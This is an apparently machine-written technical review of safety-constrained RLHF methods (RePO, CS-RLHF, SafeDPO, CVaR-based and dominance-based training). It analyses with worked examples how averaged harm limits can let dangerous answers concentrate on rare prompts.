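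Even a perfect measure would not show who is harmed. The 1,000 people might all have the same rare illness, for which the model always gives the wrong dose. Safe answers to everyone else don't help them, and they can't know that their question is one of the dangerous ones.

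## How are limits on each prompt or response trained, and do they hold?

The limits hold for most responses but not for all. Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) as an alternative to Safe RLHF, and it is the most direct attempt to train a language model under a per-response constraint. After RePO training, the cost model classified 4% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and 9% from a 3-billion-parameter model as unsafe. With Safe RLHF, the unsafe share was more than twice as high for both models. Nearly all the evidence concerns limits on single responses, not per-prompt thresholds.

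### An average that must be exactly zero

RePO replaces the cost C with its positive part, the rectified cost C⁺ = max(C, 0), and aims for an average of exactly zero.

Peng and colleagues turn this into an objective for training. Their Theorem 1 states that the strict constraint on every response is equivalent to the problem

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[R(x, y)] + β · KL + λ · E[C⁺(x, y)]

The proof fixes a policy and maximises over λ. If the policy has any chance of giving an unsafe response, E[C⁺] is above zero and the whole expression grows without bound as λ increases. If the policy never gives an unsafe response, the last term is zero for every λ, and only the reward and the KL penalty remain. Minimising over policies therefore excludes every policy that can give an unsafe response and selects the best of the others.

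Peng and colleagues stress that this λ is a penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier. It can only rise, so a very low mean cost never reduces the penalty on the remaining unsafe responses.

### One training step

The policy first answers a batch of 128 prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. RePO then sorts the responses into a safe group, with costs of at most zero, and an unsafe group. The safe responses train the policy on helpfulness alone. For each unsafe response, the training signal is

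(reward signal − λ · cost signal)/(1 + λ)

When λ is 1, reward and cost count equally. When λ is 15, cost counts fifteen times as much as reward, and an unsafe response's reward counts a sixteenth as much as a safe one's.

RePO uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from the advantage rather than directly from the cost. The advantage is roughly a response's actual cost minus the cost predicted by a separate network, the critic. An unsafe response can have a negative cost advantage if the critic predicted a higher cost, so taking the positive part of the advantage would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues therefore separate them by the sign of the cost, C.

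At the end of the step, λ rises by a step size times the batch average of C⁺. Alpaca-7B, the larger starting model, had a mean cost of 6.24 on the test prompts, so its average C⁺ must be at least 6.24. With the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used, λ would rise by more than 0.6 per batch if the training prompts were similar. The rise slows as violations become rarer. If 4% of responses were unsafe and scored +8 on average, λ would rise by only about 0.03 per batch.

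### How safe the trained models were

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on the same prompts and with the same judges as the Safe RLHF models:

| Measure | RePO on Alpaca-7B | RePO on Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean reward | +1.01 | +0.16 |
| Mean cost | −13.85 | −12.43 |
| Safe, by cost model | 96.08% | 91.46% |
| Safe, by GPT-4o | 72.03% | 68.60% |
| GPT-4o prefers the RePO answer to the starting model's | 67.64% | 65.31% |
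| GPT-4o prefers the starting model's answer | 7.95% | 9.50% |

On Alpaca-7B, the mean cost was only 1.35 points lower than under Safe RLHF, but the share of unsafe responses fell from 9.42% to 3.92%, so comparing the two models by mean cost would miss most of the improvement.

The reward rose slightly, whereas Safe RLHF had lowered it on both models. This fits RePO's design, which does not train an already safe answer, such as one about cooking, to become safer.

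Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, a test that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. But the training settings also differed, so better tuning might account for part of the gain.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues claim better safety "across nearly all prompts". For prompts like those in training, the cost model's count supports a claim close to this, though it covers only one response per prompt. GPT-4o still rated about three in ten responses unsafe, but most of the prompts in that evaluation came from outside datasets, which the theorem doesn't cover.

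### A cap on the penalty

The theorem requires a penalty that can grow without limit. In the runs, Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 on Alpaca-7B and at 80 on Llama3.2-3B, to keep it from growing too fast to control. Once λ reaches a cap of 15, the objective is

maximise E[R(x, y)] − 15 · E[C⁺(x, y)] − β · KL

This is again a penalty on an average. Very safe answers no longer offset dangerous ones, but a dangerous answer's own reward can still outweigh its penalty. The best policy follows the same exponential formula as before, with C⁺ in place of C.

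Suppose that β is 1 and that the reference policy gives a refusal and a dangerous answer equally often. The refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost below zero. The dangerous answer has a reward of 6, but the cost model underrates the danger and scores it at only +0.1. At λ = 15 the answer pays 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 and keeps 4.5, so the best policy gives it about 99% of the time. The result depends heavily on the score:

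| Cost of the dangerous answer | Probability at λ = 15 | Probability at λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| +0.1 | 99% | 12% |
| +0.5 | 18% | practically 0 |
| +1 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

A capped penalty therefore works well against answers that the cost model scores as clearly unsafe. It works poorly against dangerous answers that score just above zero, and even an unlimited penalty has no effect on those that score just below zero. As under Safe RLHF, how often a prompt occurs does not affect these probabilities.

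The actual runs probably penalized narrow violations more than the table suggests. Peng and colleagues scaled the reward signal to a tenth on Alpaca-7B and to a twentieth on Llama3.2-3B, which gives cost more weight within the unsafe group. Their algorithm also computes the cost advantage from ordinary costs, not from their positive parts, so an unsafe answer is penalized more when the alternative answer to the same prompt is safer. If a policy refuses half the time, at a cost of −12.5, and gives a dangerous answer the other half, at a cost of +0.1, the expected cost is −6.2. The dangerous answer then counts as 6.3 points worse than expected, although its positive part is only 0.1.

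But the rule also changes abruptly at a score of zero. If the dangerous answer scored −0.1, the rule would put it in the safe group, and training would reward it for its helpfulness alone.

### Rectifying the average instead of each cost

Pandit and colleagues also use a positive part in their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), but they apply it after averaging:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ · max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0)

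Here d is the limit, and λ stays fixed at 20 throughout training. Suppose two answers have costs of −10 and +5, and the limit is 0. RePO takes the positive parts first, then averages 0 and 5 to get 2.5. CS-RLHF averages the costs first and gets −2.5, whose positive part is 0, so it adds no penalty for the unsafe answer.

During training, CS-RLHF applies this test to the mean of each batch. If the batch mean is within the limit, the cost signal disappears for every response in the batch, including the unsafe ones. If the mean is slightly over the limit, the full penalty weight returns. Safe RLHF instead lowers λ gradually when the mean is low. Both methods respond to the mean, but CS-RLHF responds faster whether it rises or falls.

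Pandit and colleagues chose a limit in expectation because they expect a per-sample limit to make optimisation brittle. This is a fair objection to searching for the single worst response, but it is less convincing against RePO, which penalises each unsafe response it samples and then averages the penalties.

They also criticise the Lagrangian method because it guarantees the constraint only on average over training iterations. A fixed penalty removes the need for that average, but harm is still averaged over prompts, so low harm on some prompts can offset high harm on others.

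Their Theorem 4.1 states that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible magnitude of the reward. If R_max were 10, a λ of 20 would guarantee an excess of at most 0.5. That is half the cost's range, because the cost in CS-RLHF is a classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, that a response is unsafe. The proof also assumes that a policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. If that average could be as low as −R_max, the bound on the excess would double.

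A standard result on exact penalties gives a stronger guarantee for the average. If the constrained problem has an exact multiplier, CS-RLHF with any fixed λ above it has the same best policy as Safe RLHF with the same limit, although the two train differently. In the example with a common and a rare prompt, the exact multiplier was 1 under the averaged limit of 0.568. With λ = 20, the best policy for CS-RLHF would therefore meet the limit exactly and still give the harmful answer to the rare prompt 88% of the time.

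Pandit and colleagues list the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5, which is hard to interpret because a mean probability can't be negative. Taken literally, these values make the limit impossible to meet, so CS-RLHF always penalizes cost, at a fixed rate. If the sign follows the convention of Safe RLHF, the limit is a mean probability of 0.4 or 0.5, and a policy could meet it while giving certainly unsafe answers to 40% of prompts.

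### Results for CS-RLHF

Pandit and colleagues varied the cost model and the training objective separately. They tested the four resulting models on their own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts in ten categories of harm. Human evaluators judged one response per prompt. On JailbreakBench, WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, also classified one response per prompt.

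| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench | Safe by WildGuard, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

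These improvements are large, and they are more credible because the human evaluators and WildGuard agreed. Replacing only the cost model helped more than replacing only the objective. Replacing both produced a gain of 34.5 points on JailbreakBench, more than the 24.5 points the separate gains would suggest.

The results don't show that limiting average harm prevents harm on each prompt. CS-RLHF gave unsafe answers to 17 of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. Unsafe answers on malware and hacking fell from 12 in 20 to 2 in 20, while those on economic harm stayed at 2 in 20. With only 20 prompts per category, small differences between categories are unreliable.

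Part of the gain probably comes from the new cost model's training data. It includes many prompts written to get past safety training, some of which Pandit and colleagues wrote in the style of JailbreakBench. Pandit and colleagues also report that the old cost model classed only 9.4% of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues, using other prompts, found that it classed 91% as safe. The two groups may have run the model differently, which would make the rows that reuse it hard to interpret.

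When Pandit and colleagues let λ, the weight of the penalty on harm, vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, their own cost model scored every plotted response as safe, but many responses became much less helpful. They chose 20 as a compromise.

In a separate test, human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF won about 59% of the harmlessness comparisons with Safe RLHF, counting ties as half, but only 52% of those with SACPO. Like Safe RLHF, SACPO uses an averaged constraint, and it lacks CS-RLHF's fixed penalty.

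### Reordering the preference data

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues had replaced with an average. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The exponential formula then gives it a probability of exactly zero:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) if y is safe, and π(y|x) = 0 if y is unsafe

Nobody can train on infinite rewards directly, so Kim and colleagues build the rule into the preference data. Each entry contains a prompt, two responses, a judgement about which is more helpful, and a safe or unsafe label for each response. SafeDPO changes the entries as follows:

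- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is discarded.

Ordinary direct preference optimisation then trains the policy on the new data, without a reward model, a cost model or a multiplier. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so a safe answer about cooking can't offset a dangerous one about poisons.

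Kim and colleagues prove that their training objective matches the one that the infinite penalty implies. They assume that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some fixed share of the probability on every prompt, and that the safety labels are correct. SafeDPO avoids the errors of a learned cost model during training, but it treats an unsafe answer labeled "safe" as an ordinary answer and may reward it for being helpful.

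If a prompt appears in the data only with two unsafe responses, the pair is discarded and the objective contains nothing about that prompt. The trained model will then answer it safely only if what it learned from other prompts carries over. Such pairs are probably common for the most dangerous requests, since a model that answers a request unsafely once often does so again.

Even when the data contain both a safe and an unsafe answer, training pushes the unsafe answer's probability toward zero but not to it. The loss for each pair is −log σ(z), where z is β times the increase, relative to the reference policy, in the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite z minimizes it. But its gradient with respect to z shrinks quickly, and at z = 5 it is under 1% of its maximum size.

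Kim and colleagues therefore subtract a margin Δ from z whenever the pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer. With Δ = 10, the pull at z = 5 is still 99% of its full strength, so a training run of ordinary length moves the answers further apart. They prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum, where the gap is infinite and subtracting 10 leaves it infinite. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Both points are right, but the margin still affects the trained model because no training run reaches the optimum.

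In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report safety near 100%, which they say comes "at the cost of conservativeness". They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on about 27,000 entries of PKU-SafeRLHF and checked for needless refusals on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Their safety figure is the best reported for any of these training methods. But it was measured on test prompts from the same dataset as the training data, and a model that refuses too readily will score well on prompts that mostly should be refused.

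### Enforcing the limit on finished answers

A system can also generate several answers and choose among them. Pandit and colleagues use this approach, known as best-of-N, and here they do apply the positive part to each response. For every prompt they generate N answers and select the one with the highest value of

R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y) − d, 0)

Answers within the limit are ranked by reward alone, and each answer above it is penalized for its own excess. If at least one of the N answers is within the limit, and λ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to a single response, and its proof again assumes that rewards aren't negative.

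At least one candidate answer must be within the limit, and this condition can fail on the prompts that matter most. If a policy answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, all ten candidates are unsafe in 35% of attempts. If it always answers a prompt dangerously, there is no safe candidate to select. A system could refuse whenever no candidate passes. The limit would then always hold, at least for the cost model's scores.

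Pandit and colleagues tested best-of-N on 80 prompts, with ten candidate answers per prompt. A human expert judged the selected answer safe on 76 prompts for CS-RLHF and on 49 for Safe RLHF. The remaining failures could come from prompts without a safe candidate or from errors in the cost model. The published counts don't separate the two.

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but also that the system finds a dangerous answer the cost model scores as safe. Pandit and colleagues note that generating a very large number may no longer lead to the best choice when the scores contain errors. In their analysis of a softer version, which picks high-scoring answers with higher probability, they assume a bound on the cost model's squared error, averaged over the reference policy's responses. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand could therefore have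 the largest possible error, 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and add only 0.0001 to the average.

Best-of-N doesn't automatically enforce a limit on each response. The version by Chittepu and colleagues subtracts λ times the whole cost from the reward, rather than penalizing only the cost above the limit, and it guarantees a limit only on the expected cost. They calculated a λ of about 0.6 for a budget of −4. With that λ, an answer with reward 5 and cost +1 scores 4.4, while a safe answer with reward 1 and cost −1 scores 1.6, so the system selects the unsafe answer. When they apply the same λ token by token, they describe the method as a heuristic and no longer claim an exact guarantee even for the average cost.

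Ji and colleagues give each response its own harm budget. Their proof relies on adding the remaining budget to the state, the information on which the next choice depends. The policy can then become more careful as the budget runs down, which a policy that sees only the text cannot do. Adding the budget also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, to which standard results apply. The guarantee concerns the harm that the cost model assigns. In practice, the system also depends on a critic's estimates of how each unfinished answer will turn out.

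A test by Pandit and colleagues gives some idea of how many unsafe answers such a guarantee would let through. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with CS-RLHF and scored them with their own cost model, which classed 898 as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6%) unsafe. The same cost model classed 786 Safe RLHF answers as safe, and the experts judged 72 of those (9%) unsafe. A filter that blocked every answer above the limit would still have let these unsafe answers through.

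## Do constraints on the worst cases prevent concentration?

Constraints on the worst cases prevent harm from concentrating on groups of prompts about as large as the tail they cover. A limit on average harm in the worst 5% of answers rules out a policy that answers one prompt in twenty dangerously. But if only one prompt in a thousand gets a dangerous answer, safe answers make up most of that 5% and offset the dangerous ones, as they do in an average over all prompts.

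### Averaging only the worst outcomes

An outcome is a prompt paired with a response the policy can give to it. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of outcomes do not exceed. If Q(0.95) is 3, then 95% of outcomes have a cost of 3 or less.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1

With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost the policy can produce, which a per-response constraint limits directly. A CVaR limit therefore lies between the averaged constraint and the per-response constraint, and α sets how close it is to each.

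Suppose that 0.1% of outcomes cost +20 and the rest cost −12.5:

| Outcomes averaged | Average cost | Cost of the dangerous answers at which the average reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −12.47 | 12,487.5 |
| Worst 5% | −11.85 | 612.5 |
| Worst 1% | −9.25 | 112.5 |
| Worst 0.1% | +20 | 0 |

Under a budget of 0, only the last limit rejects this policy. The worst 5% contains 49 safe outcomes for every dangerous one.

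A CVaR limit is still much stricter than a limit on the mean. If safe answers have a cost of −m and dangerous ones a cost of +M, a limit on the worst fraction α of answers allows α times the share of dangerous answers that a limit on the mean allows with the same budget. With costs of −12.5 and +20 and a budget of 0, limiting the worst 5% reduces the largest allowed share from 38% to 1.9%.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR for rewards. In terms of costs, CVaR is the highest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome gets more than 1/α times its normal weight. For any group that makes up at least α of the prompt distribution, one permitted reweighting puts all the weight on that group, so the group's mean cost can't exceed the CVaR. A limit of 0 on the worst 5% therefore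 keeps the mean cost at or below 0 for every group that makes up at least 5% of the prompts, including groups that nobody has thought of. This argument doesn't cover a group that makes up 0.1% of the prompts, because it can get at most 20 times its normal weight, which is 2% of the total.

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR by giving each quantile its own weight φ(q):

ρ = ∫ Q(q) · φ(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

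The weights φ(q) in a spectral risk measure can't be negative, can't fall as q rises, and must integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/α on the top share α and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. Smoother choices have the same weakness, because a rare outcome gets at most φ(1) times its weight in the mean. With φ(q) = 3q², for example, the 0.1% of outcomes that are dangerous get 0.3% of the weight, and the spectral risk is −12.40.

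### The worst answers or the worst prompts?

CVaR ranks a set of outcomes, and there are three ways to choose that set from prompts and responses. In the earlier example, one policy answers every prompt dangerously 1% of the time, and the other always answers 1% of prompts dangerously. Suppose dangerous answers have a harm score of +20 and safe ones −12.5.

| Where the worst 1% is taken | Harm spread over all prompts | Harm concentrated on 1% of prompts |
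|---|---|---|
| Among all outcomes, pooled | +20 | +20 |
| Among the responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | +20 | −12.2 |
| Among prompts, ranked by their mean cost | −12.2 | +20 |

The pooled version rejects both policies under a budget of 0 but can't distinguish them, because the pooled distribution of costs doesn't record which prompt each cost came from. No statistic computed from that distribution can detect concentration itself. The second version doesn't detect the concentrated policy. Making α smaller would not help, because the costs of each prompt's worst responses would still be averaged across prompts.

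The third version targets dangerous prompts directly, and as α shrinks it approaches a per-prompt threshold. But it requires estimating the mean cost for each prompt, which takes many responses. The methods below use the first or second version.

### More confidence in the same average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* calls a policy unsafe if its mean cost exceeds a limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, guarantees that the probability of returning an unsafe policy is at most δ, for example 10%. The guarantee therefore constrains mean cost rather than rare failures, although it is stated as a limit on the probability of an unsafe result.

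The procedure sets some prompts aside before training. The trained policy then answers these m prompts, and the test computes an upper bound on its mean cost:

sample mean + t · (sample standard deviation)/√m

Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

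The procedure addresses the risk that a policy meets the limit on a sample by luck. In 30 trials, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 training prompts, it never returned a policy over the limit. About 30 successes without a failure are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%.

But offsetting occurs in the true mean, so estimating the mean more accurately does not remove it. In the example with +20 on 0.1% of outcomes, a test on 4,000 prompts would typically give an upper bound of about −12.45. The policy would pass even with a limit of −12, the strictest in the HC-RLHF experiments. A larger test set would bring the bound closer to the true mean of −12.47, making the policy slightly easier to approve.

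The standard-deviation term that HC-RLHF adds during training hardly helps either. With the multiple of about 0.5 worked out earlier, the dangerous 0.1% adds only half a point. An unusually safe answer can also raise the standard deviation, so the term doesn't penalize only harm.

The theorem assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, and the paper warns that harmful prompts that were rare in training may later become more common.

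### Comparing whole distributions

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) takes a more ambitious approach. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose to compare the trained policy with the reference policy at every quantile. The trained policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q from 0 to 1

This is first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost. Its mean cost, every CVaR and every spectral risk are therefore no higher than the reference policy's, so nobody has to choose a tail fraction.

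Even full dominance wouldn't rule out concentration. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer to every prompt 5% of the time. A trained policy that always gives a dangerous answer to 5% of prompts, and never to the rest, has the same distribution of costs, so it meets the condition. The condition is also relative to the reference policy, so if the worst 0.1% of that policy's answers have a cost of +20, the trained policy's may too.

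Dominance is hard to train for directly, and two policies often can't be ranked by it because each is better at some quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues therefore add up the improvements:

L(π, ref) = ∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq

They maximise the reward minus the KL penalty, subject to L(π, ref) ≥ κ. A weighted version multiplies each gap by w(q), so improvements in the tail can count for more.

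The integral is also the solution to an optimal transport problem, the problem of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Adding a small entropy term makes this problem smooth, so the method can calculate how L changes when a quantile moves. At each training step, the method samples responses from both policies, scores them, estimates the quantiles and updates the policy being trained.

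### A worse tail can pass

The constraint as written is weaker than dominance. It counts quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse.

Suppose half of the reference policy's outcomes cost −10 and half cost +10. After training, 95% cost −12.5 and 5% cost +40. The lower half has improved by 2.5 points, and the next 45% by 22.5 points. The total is

0.5 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 22.5 ≈ 11.4

which meets κ = 10, the value in the RAD experiments. The worst 5% adds nothing to the sum and subtracts nothing from it, so it could cost +400 and the policy would still pass.

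Weighting the worst 10% doesn't stop the worst cases from getting worse. With this weighting, half of the tail improves by 22.5 points, which gives a weighted sum of 11.25 and again meets κ = 10, but the mean cost of the worst 10% rises from 10 to 13.75.

RAD's central theorem has a condition that covers this case. For any weighting w, with ρ_w as the corresponding risk,

ρ_w(ref) − ρ_w(π) = L_w(π, ref) − L_w(ref, π)

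The last term adds up the quantiles at which the trained policy is worse, so meeting the constraint guarantees that the risk falls by at least κ minus that term. In the example, the term is 15 and the risk rises by 3.75. The full reduction of κ is guaranteed only if the term is zero, meaning that no quantile with any weight has got worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect the term to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not require this.

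The same equation shows that the unweighted constraint is looser than an ordinary limit on the mean. Every policy that lowers the mean cost by κ must have positive gaps that add up to at least κ, so it meets RAD's constraint. The reverse doesn't hold, because the example policy meets RAD's constraint but its mean of −9.9 would narrowly fail a limit of −10. A second constraint that held L_w(ref, π) at zero would fix this.

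Actual training may do better than the constraint requires. Each response receives a bonus based on how many of the policy's estimated cost quantiles are at or above its own cost, so a safe answer receives more than a dangerous one. But the bonus depends only on rank, so once an answer's cost exceeds all of the estimated quantiles, making the answer ten times worse doesn't reduce the bonus further. The multiplier also falls when the constraint has slack, as in Safe RLHF.

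### RAD on BeaverTails and HarmBench

The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B and preference data from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset that also labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Chittepu and colleagues trained RAD three times with each of seven weightings. They set the Safe RLHF limit to −10 to require the same improvement, since the reference policy's mean cost was about 0.

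They then used the cost model to count safe responses to the BeaverTails test prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' answers was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Some of these comparisons were ties.

| Weighting of the quantiles | Safe, BeaverTails | RAD less harmful, HarmBench | Safe RLHF less harmful, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
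| Around the 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear, 2q | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang, from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power, 3q² | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The paper says that RAD models consistently produce a higher share of safe responses than the baselines, but on BeaverTails two of the seven RAD models scored below Safe RLHF, which scored 93%. The model before safety training scored 55%. The RAD version weighted around the 90% quantile also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

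The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, but the mean of its worst 10% was clearly lower. Comparing the two models by mean cost would therefore have favoured the one with the worse tail. The CVaR version also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

RAD and Safe RLHF use different training algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference between them. The CVaR and equal-weighting versions both use RAD's algorithm, so comparing them avoids this problem. The safe share rose from 92% with equal weighting to 97% with CVaR, although the 92% has a standard deviation of 5 points across three runs.

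It's less clear what "safe" means in these figures. The paper describes a cost model trained only on comparisons, so a cost of zero may be as arbitrary as in HC-RLHF. But it also describes the procedure as following Safe RLHF, which uses safety labels.

On HarmBench, the power and exponential weightings have the clearest lead over Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Pairwise wins don't measure severity, so these results can't show whether the most severe failures became rarer. The smallest tail in the experiments was 10%, a hundred times larger than the group in the worked example.

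### Training on the worst answers in each batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same objection to Safe RLHF, that good scores can offset bad ones. Its method drops the cost budget and trains the policy on its own worst answers.

The model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and only the answers with the lowest returns (the reward after the KL penalty) are used to update the policy. A policy trained only on failures may never learn what a good answer looks like, so the starting model has already been fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and training begins with the whole batch. The share of the batch used then shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches α.

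The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue toxic comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better:

| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

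Risk-averse training did better in every row. GPT-2 has 117 million parameters here and GPT-J has 6 billion. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that stopped after 70% of the training data.

"Worst" in these results refers to the prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues picked the test prompts whose own text was most negative or toxic, then averaged the scores of the continuations. The results show that the method helps on a recognisable group of hard prompts, but not how bad the worst continuations were or whether a few ordinary-looking prompts still led to toxic text.

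The method ranks answers from the whole batch together, so it corresponds to the pooled version of CVaR. Tests on film reviews used values of α from 0.4 down to 0.2. At 0.2, the worst 0.1% of outcomes would make up 0.5% of the answers that train the policy, five times their normal share, but most of the training would still concern other failures. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the average reward only from 1.74 to 1.76 and made the model slightly worse at predicting coherent text.

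Much smaller fractions run into a shortage of examples, because in a batch of 128 answers, the worst 1% is a single answer.

These tasks also involve no conflict between helpfulness and harm, because the only aim is a positive or non-toxic continuation. In Safe RLHF, a dangerous answer may earn a high reward for being useful. Selecting low-reward answers would then tend to miss dangerous answers like this, unless the reward also included a large enough penalty for harm.

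### Choosing the tail after training

Different uses need different tail fractions, and retraining a model for each one is expensive. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes α as an input along with the prompt. A developer can then ask for more caution in a medical application than in creative writing.

For costs, their method rests on another way to write CVaR:

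CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α }

The best η is the harm score at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. A second network predicts this threshold for each prompt and each α, and outcomes beyond it count 1/α times as much. The policy adjusts some of its attention parameters according to α, which gave more reliable control than stating the risk level in the prompt.

In the main experiments, the policy was a model with only 70 million parameters. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used values in between. On prompts from the Safe RLHF project, the mean costs in the tail were:

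| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | +2.83 | +2.38 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| A separate policy for each tail | −8.58 | −9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | −8.54 | −9.19 |

The single policy nearly matches policies trained for each tail separately. The policy in the second row is within half a point of the others on the worst 80% but about three points behind on the worst 20%, so a broad average again hides a difference in the tail. Training for the worst cases doesn't seem to reduce broader harmlessness here, since the policy trained for the worst 10% also does well on the worst 80%. But this test scores only harmlessness, so it can't detect a loss of helpfulness.

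The objective doesn't prevent concentration, however small α is. It takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a policy that is always dangerous on 1% of prompts can look very safe. Liu and colleagues describe the risk-averse method of Chaudhary and colleagues the same way, as each prompt's CVaR averaged over prompts. But the algorithm Chaudhary and colleagues give ranks the whole batch together, and this difference determines whether averaging hides the dangerous prompts.

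Liu and colleagues say that there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing α, and that energy planners often try values from 0.1 down to 0.01. They also warn that someone could raise α to make a model less cautious, and recommend that developers of high-stakes systems restrict α to a tested range.

### Errors matter more in the tail

A limit on the worst cases depends on the cost model's accuracy in those cases, where its mistakes do the most damage. Under a CVaR limit, an error on an outcome in the tail can count 1/α times as much as it would in the mean.

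Ni and Lai analyze how this affects learning when someone deliberately flips some of the preference labels. They bound the regret, which is the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one. The bound has two main terms, one for ordinary sampling noise, which grows as 1/√α, and one for flipped labels, which grows as 1/α. Moving from the mean (α = 1) to the worst 1% (α = 0.01) multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. These are upper bounds for a simplified problem with linear rewards, not measurements on language models.

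The proposed remedy is to give less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still uncertain, because a false label does the most harm there. This makes sense against tampering, but comparisons involving a rare kind of request are likely to be among the uncertain ones, so the remedy could also give less weight to honest labels about rare dangers.

A different problem arises when the cost model scores a dangerous answer as safe. If the answer gets a score of −12.5, for example, it never enters the tail, whatever the choice of α.

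### A budget for each group of prompts

A developer who knows which kinds of request are dangerous could give each kind its own budget:

E[C(x, y) | x belongs to group g] ≤ b_g for every group g

A budget for the average harm in each group of prompts becomes the averaged constraint if there is only one group, and the per-prompt threshold if every prompt is its own group. None of the language-model methods described so far uses such budgets in training, although their evaluations often break results down by category.

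Each group would then have its own multiplier. With a dozen or so groups, training could update each multiplier separately, without the network that per-prompt multipliers need. As with a per-prompt threshold, a group's limit wouldn't depend on its share of D, so a developer could protect people with a rare illness even if they send only one prompt in a million.

A CVaR limit therefore protects every group above a certain size, including those nobody has named, while group budgets protect only the groups someone has named, whatever their size.

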